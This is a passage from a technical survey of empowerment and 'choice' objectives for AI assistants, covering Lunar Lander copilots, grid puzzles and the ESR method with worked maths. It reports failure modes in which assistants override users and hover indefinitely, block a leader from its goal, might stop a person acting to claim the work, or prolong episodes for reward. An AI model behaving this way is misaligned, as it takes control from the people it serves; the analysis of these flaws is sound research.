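The goal-inference assistant on the grid was much simpler than one that fully solves an assistance game by planning for what it will learn and how the person will respond. In *Scalably Solving Assistance Games* (2024), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues first showed their Minecraft assistant working with simulated people. The 2025 version, AssistanceZero, added the study with real players.

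Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. It could build a house from a known plan but was nearly useless at helping with an unknown one. They think this is because it had to learn to predict the goal and to act on that prediction at the same time, from a very noisy reward. Most blocks it placed early in training were wrong and lost points, so it learned to place hardly any. Even with several modifications, it built only about 7% of the house. AssistanceZero, which learns to predict the goal separately and then uses the prediction to plan, built about 27%.

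One modification to PPO rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from acting so that it could do the work itself.

AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, it broke the others. Du and colleagues' simulated person couldn't correct the assistant this way because they couldn't touch the blocks. This makes the grid a harsh test of recovery from mistakes, although some real situations are similar, such as a robot putting something heavy in front of a person who can't lift it.

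Participants rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 on average, below an expert human player in the helper role (4.0) but above an assistant trained to imitate one (1.7). Laidlaw and colleagues modelled the person being helped by combining planning with imitation of recorded play, because models that simply maximised reward predicted real players badly and built much faster than they did.

Language offers a more direct way to handle goals missing from the list. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) lets the list change during a conversation. A shopper might begin by asking for cake ingredients, then specify a vanilla cake for twelve, and later rule out dairy. A language model proposes new goals, removes unlikely ones and ranks the rest. Ma and colleagues found that this improved results in shopping, household and coding tasks. Exact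 inference is intractable with an open-ended list, so they use an approximation, which they do not claim is optimal.

The assistant can also ask questions. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), the assistant considers possible answers to a question and estimates how much better it could act after hearing them than it could immediately. It asks only if that improvement exceeds the penalty for asking. On the grid, if the penalty were one step for a question and 1,000 steps for covering the goal, asking would be worthwhile whenever it lowered the chance of covering the goal by more than one in a thousand.

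In a household planning test, this method satisfied 56–59% of the simulated users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask for clarification, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct the assistant afterwards, it often acted first and left corrections to them. Exact planning is intractable here too, so Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant looks only one exchange ahead.

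All of these methods depend on the assistant detecting its own uncertainty, and larger models are not reliably better at this. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) measured language models' certainty when they committed to an interpretation of a user's task. Within each model family tested, the larger models generally ranked the right task higher. But on one set of tasks, the larger of two Qwen3.5 models was confidently wrong in 17.9% of cases, compared with 4.8% for the smaller. A hybrid that switched to empowerment only when it was unsure would not switch in these cases, when the person would need it most.

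Better inference can also increase empowerment directly. In the game with two Tetris shapes, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's remedy can raise the person's influence over the finished shape from 0 bits to 1 bit, because the person can then get either shape regardless of what the robot first believed. They call the robot's strategy "maximally empowering", though it works by inferring the person's goal.

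## A copilot for a simulated lunar lander: does the person stay in control?

Du and colleagues claim that empowerment lets an assistant help people without limiting their autonomy. In their hallway example, a robot can either carry the person or clear the path so the person can walk. They accept that carrying is sometimes more appropriate, but they want assistants to amplify what people can do rather than replace it.

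However, empowerment measures the situation a person is in, regardless of how they got there. If the hallway leads to a large open room, carrying the person into that room also raises their empowerment. So the autonomy claim needs testing, and the second experiment by Du and colleagues is a demanding test. In the grid experiment, the assistant moved only the blocks, but here it is a copilot that steers the same simulated spacecraft as the person, which researchers call shared autonomy. The copilot has no obstacles to move aside, so it can help only by replacing the person's commands with its own.

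### Sharing the thrusters

In the game Lunar Lander, the player has a main engine and two side thrusters and must land between two flags, which appear in a new place each time. At every step they choose one of six commands: steer left, right or not at all, with the main engine on or off. The game runs at 50 frames a second, and most people find it extremely hard.

The copilot builds on a design by Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. From the lander's state and the person's command, it estimates the long-term value Q of each of the six actions. If the person's command is good enough, the copilot carries it out. Otherwise it picks the most similar action that is good enough, which means any action a that satisfies

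Q(a) − Q_min ≥ (1 − α) · (Q_max − Q_min)

Q_max and Q_min are the values of the best and worst actions, and α is the copilot's tolerance. Suppose the values run from 0 to 10 and the person's command is worth 5. With a tolerance of 0.6, a command must be worth at least 4, so the copilot accepts it. With a tolerance of 0.3, the minimum rises to 7, so the copilot overrides the person. At α = 0 the copilot always takes the action it considers best, and at α = 1 it never intervenes.

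The copilot can't see the flags, but it earns a reward when the lander comes down between them. To earn this reward reliably, it has to learn to use the person's commands as clues to where the flags are, so Du and colleagues gave it a memory of the person's last 20 actions. They acknowledge that a copilot trained this way implicitly tries to infer the goal. They added empowerment as an extra term in the reward, as on the grid, and compared this copilot with one trained without that term. The experiment therefore tests whether empowerment improves a copilot that already has a reason to infer the goal, and leaves open whether empowerment could completely replace goal inference.

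### Ten random flights

Du and colleagues used their proxy instead of calculating empowerment so that the copilot could keep up with a person playing in real time. From each state, they simulated 10 flights with random actions and took the variance of the lander's final positions. The variance is high for a steady lander far above the ground, which can end up in many different places, and low for one that is tilted and falling fast, which will hit the ground at about the same spot whatever the thrusters do.

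Suppose the final position varies in one dimension and follows a bell curve with variance V, and noise adds a much smaller variance N. The mutual information between actions and position is then about ½ log2(V/N) bits. If N is the same in every state, variance and mutual information rank the states in the same order. If N differs between states, ranking by variance can be wrong, as it was for the lift with faulty wiring.

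Even without noise, variance measures how far apart the outcomes are rather than how many there are. If a lander can reach only two spots, 10 metres apart, and random flights reach both equally often, the variance is 25 and the empowerment is 1 bit. If it can reach eleven spots spaced a metre apart, again equally often, the empowerment rises to log2 11, or 3.46 bits, but the variance falls to 10, so the proxy ranks the lander with fewer options higher.

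A sample of 10 flights also gives only a rough estimate of the variance. If the final positions follow a bell curve, the estimate's standard error is about 47% of the true variance. This may matter little, because training averages over many states.

The autonomy claim depends more on whose influence the proxy measures. The random actions move the lander, and the person and the copilot have the same six actions, so the proxy measures how easily whoever has the controls can steer the lander. In any given state, a copilot that carries out every command earns the same bonus as one that ignores them all. Du and colleagues expected the bonus to help the person because a stable lander is easier to fly, which is reasonable as long as the copilot lets the person fly it.

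### Simulated pilots

Du and colleagues first tried the copilots with simulated pilots, most of which were deliberately flawed versions of a well-trained pilot. They tested each pairing over 100 games, repeated with 10 random seeds, and reported the best landing rate for each pilot.

| Pilot | Alone | Copilot without empowerment | Copilot with empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0% | 5.9% | 9.7% |
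| Laggy: repeats its last action 85% of the time | 11.9% | 38.4% | 37.3% |
| Noisy: takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6% | 8.5% | 30.7% |
| Sensor: steers towards the flags but never uses the main engine | 0% | 2.8% | 10.8% |

The noisy pilot gained most from empowerment, while the laggy pilot gained nothing. But the ordinary copilot used as the baseline left the noisy pilot worse off than flying alone. In 2018 experiments by Reddy and colleagues, a similar copilot raised a noisy pilot's landing rate from 15% to 24%. The experiments differ in their details, but this suggests that the gain from empowerment would have looked smaller against a better-trained baseline. Du and colleagues also tuned the weight on empowerment, trying values between 0.00001 and 10 and keeping the one that worked best, c_emp = 0.001. The baseline had no equivalent setting to tune.

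The sensor pilot's results suggest that the improvement came from the copilot learning to fly more steadily, not from learning to use the pilot's steering to find the goal. This pilot's steering indicates which way the flags are, and the copilot has to do the rest. With empowerment, the pair landed successfully in 10.8% of games, compared with 9.7% when the pilot gave no information. Over about 1,000 games each, a difference this small could easily be chance.

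### Twenty people

For the main study, Du and colleagues recruited 20 people. After 25 practice games, each person played 50 games with each copilot, without being told how the two differed. The order of the copilots varied between participants to keep changes in skill during the session from distorting the comparison. Both copilots had trained for 500 games with the laggy pilot and kept learning as the person played.

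The average landing rate was 17% with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot (p < 0.0001). In 50 games, that is an increase from about 8 landings to about 16. This is good evidence that the extra term helped real people land, but it doesn't show that they had more control. For that, Du and colleagues asked participants how far they agreed with seven statements, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). These four are the most relevant:

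| Statement | With empowerment | Without | p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The copilot made parts of the task easier | 6.4 | 5.55 | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| The copilot increased my performance | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.032 | 0.21 |
| I had sufficient control over the lander | 4.7 | 3.6 | 0.025 | 0.175 |
| The copilot often overrode useful controls | 4.5 | 5.35 | 0.053 | 0.371 |

Even if the copilots were identical, seven independent questions would have about a 30% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by multiplying each p-value by the number of questions. After correction, only the statement that the copilot made parts of the task easier remains significant.

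The correction is strict, and 20 people are too few to detect a modest difference reliably. All seven answers favoured the empowerment copilot, so it is plausible that people felt more in control with it, but the study doesn't establish this. Participants also tended to agree that even the empowerment copilot often overrode useful commands, with an average answer above the midpoint of 4. They commented that it generally kept the lander more stable but left them less control over the side thrusters.

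The study also had no condition in which people played without a copilot, so it can show which of the two copilots people preferred, but not how much control they gave up by accepting one.

### Asking people about control directly

McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) later made the missing comparison in *Shared Autonomy with IDA*. Eight people played Lunar Lander alone, with a standard copilot, and with a copilot that intervened selectively. The standard copilot adjusted every command to look more like an expert's. The selective one replaced a command only if its own action was better for every possible goal. For example, a burst of thrust that would flip the lander is a mistake wherever the flags are.

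People landed successfully in 14% of games when playing alone, 68.2% with the standard copilot and 91.7% with the selective one. McMahan and colleagues also asked participants how much control they felt they had and how much they believed their inputs affected the lander's path. Participants rated both significantly higher with the selective copilot than with the standard one (p < 0.01), and their ratings of influence with the selective copilot were similar to those for playing alone. The study had only eight participants, so the size of these effects is uncertain, but the questions address the autonomy claim directly.

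McMahan and colleagues argue that empowerment typically performs worse than goal inference because it doesn't directly help the person reach a goal, although they didn't test an empowerment copilot themselves. Their own method requires more information than empowerment does, because it relies on an expert, trained in simulation, that can estimate how good each action is for each goal. But it also gives the copilot a direct rule for when to leave the person alone, which the empowerment bonus lacks.

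A study of a powered wheelchair supports the same conclusion. *Locomotion Variability and User Experience in Smart Wheelchair Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) found that continuous assistance significantly reduced people's sense of agency, compared with both no assistance and assistance only where precision mattered. So people's sense of control seems to depend both on whether they succeed and on when the assistant intervenes.

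### Less influence now, more influence later

A copilot can also reduce a person's control over the lander's next movement while increasing their control over where it ends up. Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) reanalysed the data from the 2018 lander study in *First Contact*. They found that the mutual information between a person's command and the lander's movement in the next step was lower when people performed better. The copilot prevented crashes by ignoring many commands, so those commands had little effect on what happened next. But a crash ends the game, after which the person can't influence where the lander goes. When Reddy and colleagues instead measured the effect of commands on the lander's position at the end of the game, its correlation with performance was positive.

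This probably explains the mixed comments in the study by Du and colleagues. Participants had less moment-to-moment control over the side thrusters but more control over where they landed. Someone who only wants to land would probably accept this trade-off, while someone who wants to learn to fly might not. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the time interval requires knowing when the person wants their commands to take effect, and they call this the main limit on how general their method is. The assistant therefore still needs to know something about what the person wants, even though it doesn't infer their goal.

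### Hovering instead of landing

When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot tended to override the person and hover, because a steady lander in mid-air can still move in many ways. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (2020) shows that a pendulum's empowerment is highest when it is upright and still, for a similar reason. Landing ends the game, after which no action makes any difference, so empowerment is zero. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) argues more generally that an agent seeking empowerment should avoid such terminal states.

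The weight on the empowerment bonus matters because the bonus comes at every step, while the landing reward comes only once. Suppose landing earns 100 points, hovering earns 2 points per step, and each step of delay makes a reward count for 1% less. Hovering for all 1,000 steps is then worth about 200 points, twice as much as landing immediately. If hovering earns only half a point per step, it is worth about 50 points and the copilot should land. The game penalises running out of time, but at the start that penalty is 1,000 steps away and counts for less than a ten-thousandth of its full size.

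A copilot that overrides every attempt to descend keeps the lander hovering, with every landing site still available but the person unable to use any of them. The empowerment proxy still gives a high score because the lander itself remains easy to steer. If the calculation included the copilot's overrides, the score would reflect the person's loss of influence over the landing.

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) described a similar mismatch, in which the task is to hold a pendulum at an angle but empowerment favours the upright position. It called such a task unnatural unless something else in the problem required it. This defence doesn't work for the lander, because landing is the purpose of the game. Du and colleagues avoided the problem by choosing the weight on empowerment that produced the most landings, so they used their own knowledge of what pilots wanted.

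Copilots without an empowerment term can also prevent landing. When McMahan and colleagues tested a standard copilot, 13.8% of its games ran out of time, compared with none when people played alone. Participants in the 2018 study by Reddy and colleagues also complained that the copilot, whose reward penalised speed and tilt, stabilised the lander too aggressively and slowed its descent. Empowerment can produce stabilising behaviour without such hand-written penalties, which Du and colleagues count as an advantage, but it can also take that behaviour to an extreme.

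### Shuffled keys

A copilot can carry out every command and still leave the person without useful control. Reddy and colleagues give the example of a keyboard with randomly reassigned keys. Each key still types a different character, so the keys can pass as much information to the screen in one step as before, even though most people could no longer type. Like the lift with the reversed switch, the keyboard gives full control only to someone who knows how it works.

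Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a related result about goals. Suppose that 90% of the time, an interface gives people whichever of two outcomes they want, and otherwise it fails in a way that reveals nothing about their goal. Someone who sees what happens learns 0.9 bits about which outcome the person wanted. If the interface swaps the two outcomes, the observer still learns 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want, which a measure based on attaining goals would detect.

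Reddy and colleagues propose a different remedy, based on the assumption that people give more consistent commands when an interface is intuitive. If x is the command, s the current state and s′ the next state, they add a second term to the person's influence:

I(x; s′ | s) + I(s; x) = I(x; (s, s′))

The added term, I(s; x), equals H(x) − H(x | s). It is high when people use many different commands overall but choose predictably in each situation. The variety matters because a frustrated person who always gave the same command would also be predictable.

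However, the remedy doesn't clearly solve the keyboard problem. The influence term equals H(x | s) − H(x | s, s′), so adding the two terms cancels H(x | s), the part that measures confusion. On a keyboard where every key types a different character, the screen always shows which key the person pressed, so H(x | s, s′) is zero and the total is H(x), the overall variety of keys pressed. Someone typing at random would therefore score at least as high as a careful typist.

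The case for the remedy is therefore mainly empirical. Reddy and colleagues calculated the score for 540,000 time steps of earlier data, in which people typed with their eyes, controlled a simulated robot arm or played Lunar Lander. In four of the five datasets, higher scores went with better performance, and the average rank correlation was 0.43. But in two of the five, they measured influence over the final state, which they chose to do after the one-step score had given the wrong result for the lander. The score may work better in practice than the formula suggests because they estimate it with a briefly trained neural network, which probably recognises consistent commands more easily.

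They also used the score to build interfaces from scratch. Twelve people moved a cursor with a mouse, and the interface rotated the direction of movement by an unknown angle. After every 10 attempts, the system calculated the score and tried another angle, up to 30 times. Within half an hour, participants reached their targets much more directly than with random rotations. The system usually settled on no rotation or a complete reversal, which people found fairly easy to compensate for. In a harder test, the paper's first author played Lunar Lander with hand gestures. After 200 games, he could usually avoid crashing and occasionally landed.

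Participants in the cursor study also rated the statement "I felt in control." Their average rating was 4.92 out of 7, against 4.08 for random interfaces, but the difference was not statistically significant. They rated the statement that the system had improved over time 5.83 on average, against 3.33 for random interfaces (p < 0.01).

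## Counting the states another agent can reach

Reddy and colleagues' score requires a record of the person's commands. A copilot has that record, but an assistant watching someone across a room usually sees where they go, not which action they chose. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) proposes a measure called choice, which can be used without knowing the actions. In its simplest form, choice is the number of states another agent can reach within a given number of steps.

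The agent that receives the help, called the leader, is a program in all the main experiments. The argument for giving the leader more choice is that being able to reach more states is useful for most goals, so an assistant that doesn't know the leader's goal can still expect to help.

### Why leave out the actions?

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) describes choice as simpler to compute than empowerment because choice depends only on the other agent's states. Empowerment requires the assistant to connect each outcome to the action that produced it. The method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* is designed to assume as little as possible about the person, but it still needs an environment that defines the person's actions.

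Choice also takes less computation than empowerment. In the 100-cell maze, the standard calculation of empowerment needed about 95 trillion rows at a horizon of twenty steps. To calculate choice, the assistant can start with the leader's present position, work out the probability of each position one step later, and repeat this twenty times, keeping track of at most 100 cells at each step.

Franzmeyer and colleagues also object that Du and colleagues' method needs privileged access to a simulator, so an assistant can't learn to help just by watching. The probabilities needed to calculate choice can be estimated from observation: if the assistant has often seen the leader in a certain cell, it can count where the leader went next. However, these counts reflect the leader's habits, so an assistant that has never seen the leader use the back door may conclude that the leader can't.

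### Three estimates of choice

Discrete choice is the plain count:

DC(s) = number of states s′ for which P(S_n = s′ | s) > 0

Here s is the present state and S_n is the leader's state n steps later. The assistant needs to know which states are possible, but not how likely they are. Finding these states is easy on a small grid but impractical in a large or continuous world. The count also gives the same weight to a state the leader reaches once in a million attempts as to one it reaches every time.

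Entropic choice takes the probabilities into account:

EC(s) = H(S_n | s) = −Σ P(S_n = s′ | s) log2 P(S_n = s′ | s)

Suppose the leader is in a long corridor and steps left, steps right or stays put with equal probability. After two steps it can be in any of five cells, so the logarithm of its discrete choice is log2 5, or 2.32 bits. Its entropic choice is lower, at 2.20 bits, because it is three times as likely to end where it started as in the farthest cell on either side. Entropic choice can never exceed the logarithm of the count, and the two are equal only if every reachable state is equally likely. The assistant can estimate entropic choice from sampled futures, but it needs a model of both the environment and the leader's behavior.

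Immediate choice looks only one step ahead and assumes that each action leads with certainty to a different state. The uncertainty about the next state is then the same as the uncertainty about the next action:

IC(s) = H(π(a | s)) = −Σ π(a | s) log2 π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the leader takes action a. This is by far the cheapest of the three, because the assistant doesn't have to simulate anything. But it needs the leader's action probabilities, which it must either have access to or estimate from what the leader does.

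The longer-range estimates need a correction when two agents share an environment. If the state includes both agents' positions, the assistant can raise the score by moving at random. For example, tossing a coin to choose between two cells would add a full bit. Franzmeyer and colleagues therefore calculate the entropy given the assistant's own actions, so its random choices no longer add to the score.

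### Adrift without oars

Suppose someone is in a boat without oars on a lagoon. The current will take it to one of eight beaches, each equally likely, and nothing the passenger does affects which one. The discrete choice is 8 and the entropic choice is log2 8, or 3 bits. The passenger's empowerment is zero, because an onlooker who knows what the passenger did can predict the beach no better than one who doesn't.

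Suppose the same person is instead on a still pond, with oars and two places to land. If they are equally likely to pick either place, their entropic choice falls to 1 bit, while their empowerment rises to 1 bit. An assistant that maximises choice would put the person in the drifting boat, while one that maximises empowerment would give them the oars.

The difference follows from the definition of mutual information:

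H(S) = I(A; S) + H(S | A)

Entropic choice, H(S), is the sum of the person's influence, I(A; S), and the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once their actions are known. In the drifting boat, it counts 3 bits even though all of them are remaining uncertainty and the person has no influence. Du and colleagues' variance proxy has a similar flaw, which is why it could not distinguish a working lift switch from a useless one.

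Correcting for the assistant's actions helps only a little. If the assistant rows the passenger to a beach itself, its actions determine the destination and the passenger's entropic choice is zero, as it should be. But the assistant can still get 3 bits by untying the boat and letting it drift.

The opposite error is also possible, where an assistant takes away someone's influence without reducing their measured choice. Suppose a person can walk to any of four rooms, and the assistant replaces this with a trolley that takes them to one of the four at random. They can still reach the same rooms with the same probabilities, so neither discrete nor entropic choice changes. Yang and colleagues make this criticism of all measures based on reachable states, because other agents or outside forces may be keeping a state accessible. They are concerned with bystanders who lose influence while an assistant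 helps someone else.

If the leader moves only by its own actions, and those actions have deterministic results once the assistant's are fixed, H(S | A) is zero and entropic choice equals effective empowerment. Simple grids meet these conditions, so success on them is little evidence of how entropic choice would work in a place with lifts, crowds or currents.

### A door and a dead end

Franzmeyer and colleagues began with two small grid puzzles. In one, a door between the leader and an apple stays open only while the assistant stands on a switch. In the other, the door is always open and the apple is in a dead end, so the assistant only has to keep out of the way. They trained the leader to seek the apple while the assistant moved at random. Then they fixed the leader's policy and trained the assistant to maximise the leader's choice.

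The experiments varied the horizon (1, 3 or 12 steps) and the discount factor (0.1 or 0.7), the number that multiplies a reward's value for each step of delay. A gain five steps away keeps about a sixth of its value at a discount factor of 0.7 but only a hundred-thousandth at 0.1, so at 0.1 the assistant has almost no reason to walk to a distant switch.

With a long horizon and the higher discount factor, the assistant held the door open in the first puzzle and stayed clear of the dead end in the second. With a short horizon and a low discount factor, it did nothing useful about the door. The worst failure came with a short horizon and the higher discount factor, when the assistant stood in the entrance to the dead end and kept the leader away from the apple.

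Empowerment had the same problem in the tunnel example. At a short horizon, the leader can reach fewer cells from inside a narrow passage than from the room, so the assistant gains by keeping the leader out of the passage.

A longer horizon helps because the leader can walk back out. Suppose the room has 20 cells, the passage has 3, and the horizon is long enough for the leader to travel between any two of them. If the assistant stands in a corner of the room, the leader can reach the other 22 cells wherever it starts. If the assistant stands in the first cell of the passage, a leader in the room can reach only the room's 20 cells, so blocking the passage now reduces the leader's choice. In the maze, a very long horizon was a problem because every cell scored the same. Here, it means the assistant has no preference about where the leader should be, but still scores lower if it shuts the leader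 out of the passage.

An assistant rewarded whenever the leader got the apple solved both puzzles. Du and colleagues' method did not solve both at any of the three horizons. It opened the door only at a horizon of 3 steps, but there it also blocked the dead end. Franzmeyer and colleagues suspect that the method's proxy mixes the assistant's own empowerment with the leader's.

Their method did better, but they chose which settings to recommend after seeing which ones got the leader to the apple. A designer who didn't know the goal couldn't run that test. They compare choosing the settings to the tuning that other reinforcement-learning methods need. That comparison is fair when a wrong setting only makes an algorithm slow or unstable, but here it produced an assistant that actively obstructed the leader.

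### Foraging and tag

For two larger games, Franzmeyer and colleagues switched to immediate choice because the longer-range estimates took too much computation. They also dropped the comparison with Du and colleagues' method, which is computationally demanding and needs a simulator.

In the foraging game, two agents can collect an apple only if they stand on different sides of it at the same time. Franzmeyer and colleagues first trained a pair of agents that shared the reward for each apple, then kept one of them as the leader. Its new partner was rewarded only for the leader's immediate choice, not for apples. They compared this partner with one that acted at random, one trained to explore as many states as possible, and one that received the reward for apples.

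The partner trained on choice performed about as well as the one trained on apples, and far better than the other two. This is impressive because it was never rewarded for apples. However, the leader had already learned to forage with a cooperative partner, so its behaviour revealed a lot about when a partner was useful.

In the tag game, adversaries chase the leader through a continuous space, and three assistants try to protect it. Each assistant's reward was the leader's immediate choice, minus a small penalty for leaving the playing area. The baselines had no assistants, assistants that moved at random, or assistants that received only this penalty. Another group of assistants was trained explicitly to protect the leader, with a large penalty each time an adversary caught it.

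The leader was caught least often with the assistants trained on choice, less often even than with those trained to prevent captures. The latter were trained on exactly what the test measured, so with perfect training nothing could have beaten them, and the result doesn't show that choice is a better goal than avoiding capture. Franzmeyer and colleagues think the difference comes from how often the reward arrives. Captures are rare, and an assistant may struggle to work out which of its earlier moves could have prevented one. The leader's choice changes at every step, so the assistant gets immediate feedback. That would make choice a useful training signal even when the designer knows the goal.

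### Mistaking hesitation for freedom

In these two games, Franzmeyer and colleagues calculated the assistant's reward directly from the leader's policy, so that errors in estimating the leader's behaviour wouldn't affect the results. This is reasonable for testing the objective, but it meant that training used more information about the leader than a record of its actions would have provided. An assistant helping a real person would have to estimate from observation how likely the person is to take each action, and the experiments don't show how well it would perform with errors in those estimates.

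Under its own assumptions, immediate choice is also effective empowerment with a horizon of one step. If every action leads to a different next state, anyone who sees the next state knows which action the leader took, so the mutual information between the action and the next state is H(A), which is the immediate choice. The results from foraging and tag are therefore at least as much evidence for one-step effective empowerment as for counting reachable states.

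The formula also rewards indecision. Imagine a person at a junction who can take any of four roads or stay put. If they know the way, they might take the right road 90% of the time and each of the other four options 2.5% of the time, which gives an immediate choice of 0.67 bits. If someone covers the signpost and the person picks at random, immediate choice rises to 2.32 bits, even though the person has the same roads available and is worse at getting where they want to go. Discrete choice would not change, because all five options are possible in both cases.

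In tag, this probably did little harm. An agent with an adversary close behind has only one or two good ways to run, so its policy is predictable, while an agent in no danger can move in many directions without being caught. So uncertainty about an agent's next action is a reasonable sign that it is safe. It is a much less reliable sign for someone close to finishing a task, who may be predictable because they know what to do next.

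Franzmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that objectives like theirs are not strictly guaranteed to increase the other agent's reward, and they cite the blocked dead end as a failure that depends on the settings. They suggest using choice alongside an ordinary reinforcement-learning objective to bias an agent towards helping others. This could discourage a robot from closing a door on someone, but the robot would need a separate safeguard against putting them in the drifting boat.

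## An assistant that learns the person's influence from experience

The drifting boat scores high on choice because that measure leaves out what the passenger does. In *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, Myers, Ellis and colleagues put the person's actions back into the measure. Their assistant learns from experience how much influence those actions have, so it doesn't need the simulator that Du and colleagues relied on. They call the method Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), after its learned representations of which states tend to follow which.

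### Influence as the person uses it

Empowerment in the original sense is a capacity, so it doesn't depend on the person's habits. Effective empowerment is the information they send when they act as they usually do. Suppose two keys lead to different places. A person who presses each key half the time has 1 bit of effective empowerment. Someone who presses the first key 90% of the time has about 0.47 bits, and someone who always presses it has none. The capacity is 1 bit in all three cases.

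ESR's objective adds this information up over time:

E(π_H, π_R) = expected value of Σ γ^t · I(a_t; s⁺ | s_t)

Here π_H and π_R are the policies of the person and the assistant, s_t is the state at step t, and a_t is the person's action. s⁺ is the state they reach after a random number of further steps. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets both how far ahead s⁺ tends to be and how much weight later steps get. At γ = 0.9, s⁺ is about ten steps ahead on average. Only a_t counts as input, and the person chooses later actions in their usual way.

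*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls the two quantities potential and effective empowerment, and illustrates them with a hiker. A hiker who seeks potential empowerment climbs to the peak, where many trails begin, and stays there, while one who seeks effective empowerment walks down different trails on different occasions.

In the example with four doors, a robot that could open only one had no reason to prefer C to B, but the person's real behaviour can give it a reason. Suppose the person tries C 80% of the time, tries B 10% of the time and otherwise stays put, and that trying a closed door leaves them in the room. Opening only C gives 0.72 bits of effective empowerment and opening only B gives 0.47, so the robot would open C. This is what Myers and colleagues mean when they say that their objective helps people reach the states they want instead of all states.

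But the benefit shrinks as the person's choices become more predictable. If they try C 98% of the time and B 1% of the time, opening C is worth only 0.14 bits. If they always try C, opening it is worth nothing. The assistant therefore has a reason to open the door only if the person's behaviour varies, because they either want different things at different times or make mistakes. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note that maximising this kind of information requires randomness, which rational pursuit of a goal tends to remove.

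Effective empowerment shares a flaw with immediate choice. Covering the signpost at the junction makes the person's actions harder to predict, which raises effective empowerment at a horizon of one step. A longer horizon helps somewhat, because a confused person is less likely to continue what they start, so each action has less effect on later outcomes. Suppose someone in a corridor steps left or right with equal probability and then takes a second step. If they always continue in the same direction, their first step carries 1 bit of information about where they end up. If they choose the second step at random, the first carries only half a bit, and after a third random step it carries about 0.31 bits.

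The choice between the two measures can change what an assistant does. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared them in 1,000 random environments of 50 states each, in which a simulated person had one of five goals and always took the best of eight actions. On average, the person's behaviour generated 85% as much information as the capacity allowed. The same state ranked highest on both measures in only 57.8% of environments. These environments made agreement more likely than usual, because every outcome was one of the person's possible goals.

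### A matching task

To calculate effective empowerment directly, the assistant would have to know how likely the person is to take each action and what would follow. ESR instead estimates it from recorded experience with three neural networks, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers:

- φ(s, a_R, a_H) represents the present state together with the assistant's action and the person's action.
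- φ′(s, a_R) represents the same situation without the person's action.
- ψ(s⁺) represents a later state.

The networks learn by matching. The program draws a batch of moments from past experience, each paired with a state that really followed it, and the networks have to work out which later state belongs to which moment. The score for a possible match is an inner product: multiply the two lists number by number and add up the results. If x_i represents moment i and y_i the state that followed it, training raises

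log [ exp(x_i · y_i) / Σ_j exp(x_i · y_j) ]

The fraction is the probability of picking the right later state from the batch if each state's chance is proportional to the exponential of its score. A second term does the same in reverse, matching each later state to its moment. Researchers call this a contrastive loss because the networks learn by contrasting true pairs with false ones.

To do well at this task, the networks must give high scores to states that are unusually likely to follow a given moment. After enough training, for a particular later state g, the scores approach

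φ(s, a_R, a_H) · ψ(g) = log [ P(g | s, a_R, a_H) / P(g) ] − log C₁

φ′(s, a_R) · ψ(g) = log [ P(g | s, a_R) / P(g) ] − log C₂

where P(g) is how common g is among later states in general, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Subtracting the second line from the first cancels P(g):

(φ − φ′) · ψ(g) = log [ P(g | s, a_R, a_H) / P(g | s, a_R) ] + log(C₂ / C₁)

The ratio measures how much more likely g is once we know what the person did. Suppose g makes up 5% of all later states, 20% of those that follow the present state and the assistant's action, and 40% if the person also takes a certain action. With logarithms to base 2 and without the constants, the two scores are 3 and 2, so the difference is 1 bit. If the person's action instead lowered the chance of g to 10%, the difference would be −1 bit. The average difference, taken over the person's actions and the states that follow, is the mutual information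 between the person's action and the later state.

The assistant receives this difference as its reward at every step, with g sampled from the states that follow. It repeatedly gathers experience with the person, retrains the networks, and improves its policy by ordinary reinforcement learning.

Myers and colleagues say that the leftover constant doesn't change which policy is best. This is true if every episode has the same length. But if the assistant can prolong an episode, a positive constant at every step rewards it for doing so, much as the empowerment bonus rewarded the lander's copilot for hovering.

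Myers and colleagues also tested variants of the method. An assistant that considered only the immediate reward did far worse than one that planned ahead. Leaving the assistant's own action out of the networks' input hurt performance most in the harder environments, probably because it made the estimates noisier. Assuming that the values of ψ follow a bell curve, which avoids sampling g, also worked less well.

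### The average distance and the largest

Myers and colleagues explain their objective geometrically. Each action leads to its own probability distribution over later states, and these distributions are the corners of a shape. They equate the mutual information with the distance from the average distribution to the farthest corner, so raising effective empowerment means making the shape bigger. They measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio between the probabilities in one distribution and those in another.

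This is true only when the person chooses actions with the probabilities that achieve the capacity. Otherwise, mutual information is the average of the distances, weighted by how often the person takes each action. For the person who presses one key 90% of the time, the two distances are log2(1/0.9) = 0.15 bits and log2(1/0.1) = 3.32 bits. Their weighted average, 0.47 bits, is the effective empowerment, and the largest distance is about seven times that. If the person presses each key half the time, both distances are 1 bit, so the average equals the largest distance.

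*The Geometry of Empowerment*, a later paper by Ji and colleagues that shares three authors with ESR, gives the correct version. It proves that potential empowerment is the radius of the smallest KL ball that contains every distribution the agent can bring about. When an agent achieves that value, every behaviour it uses lies at exactly this distance from the centre.

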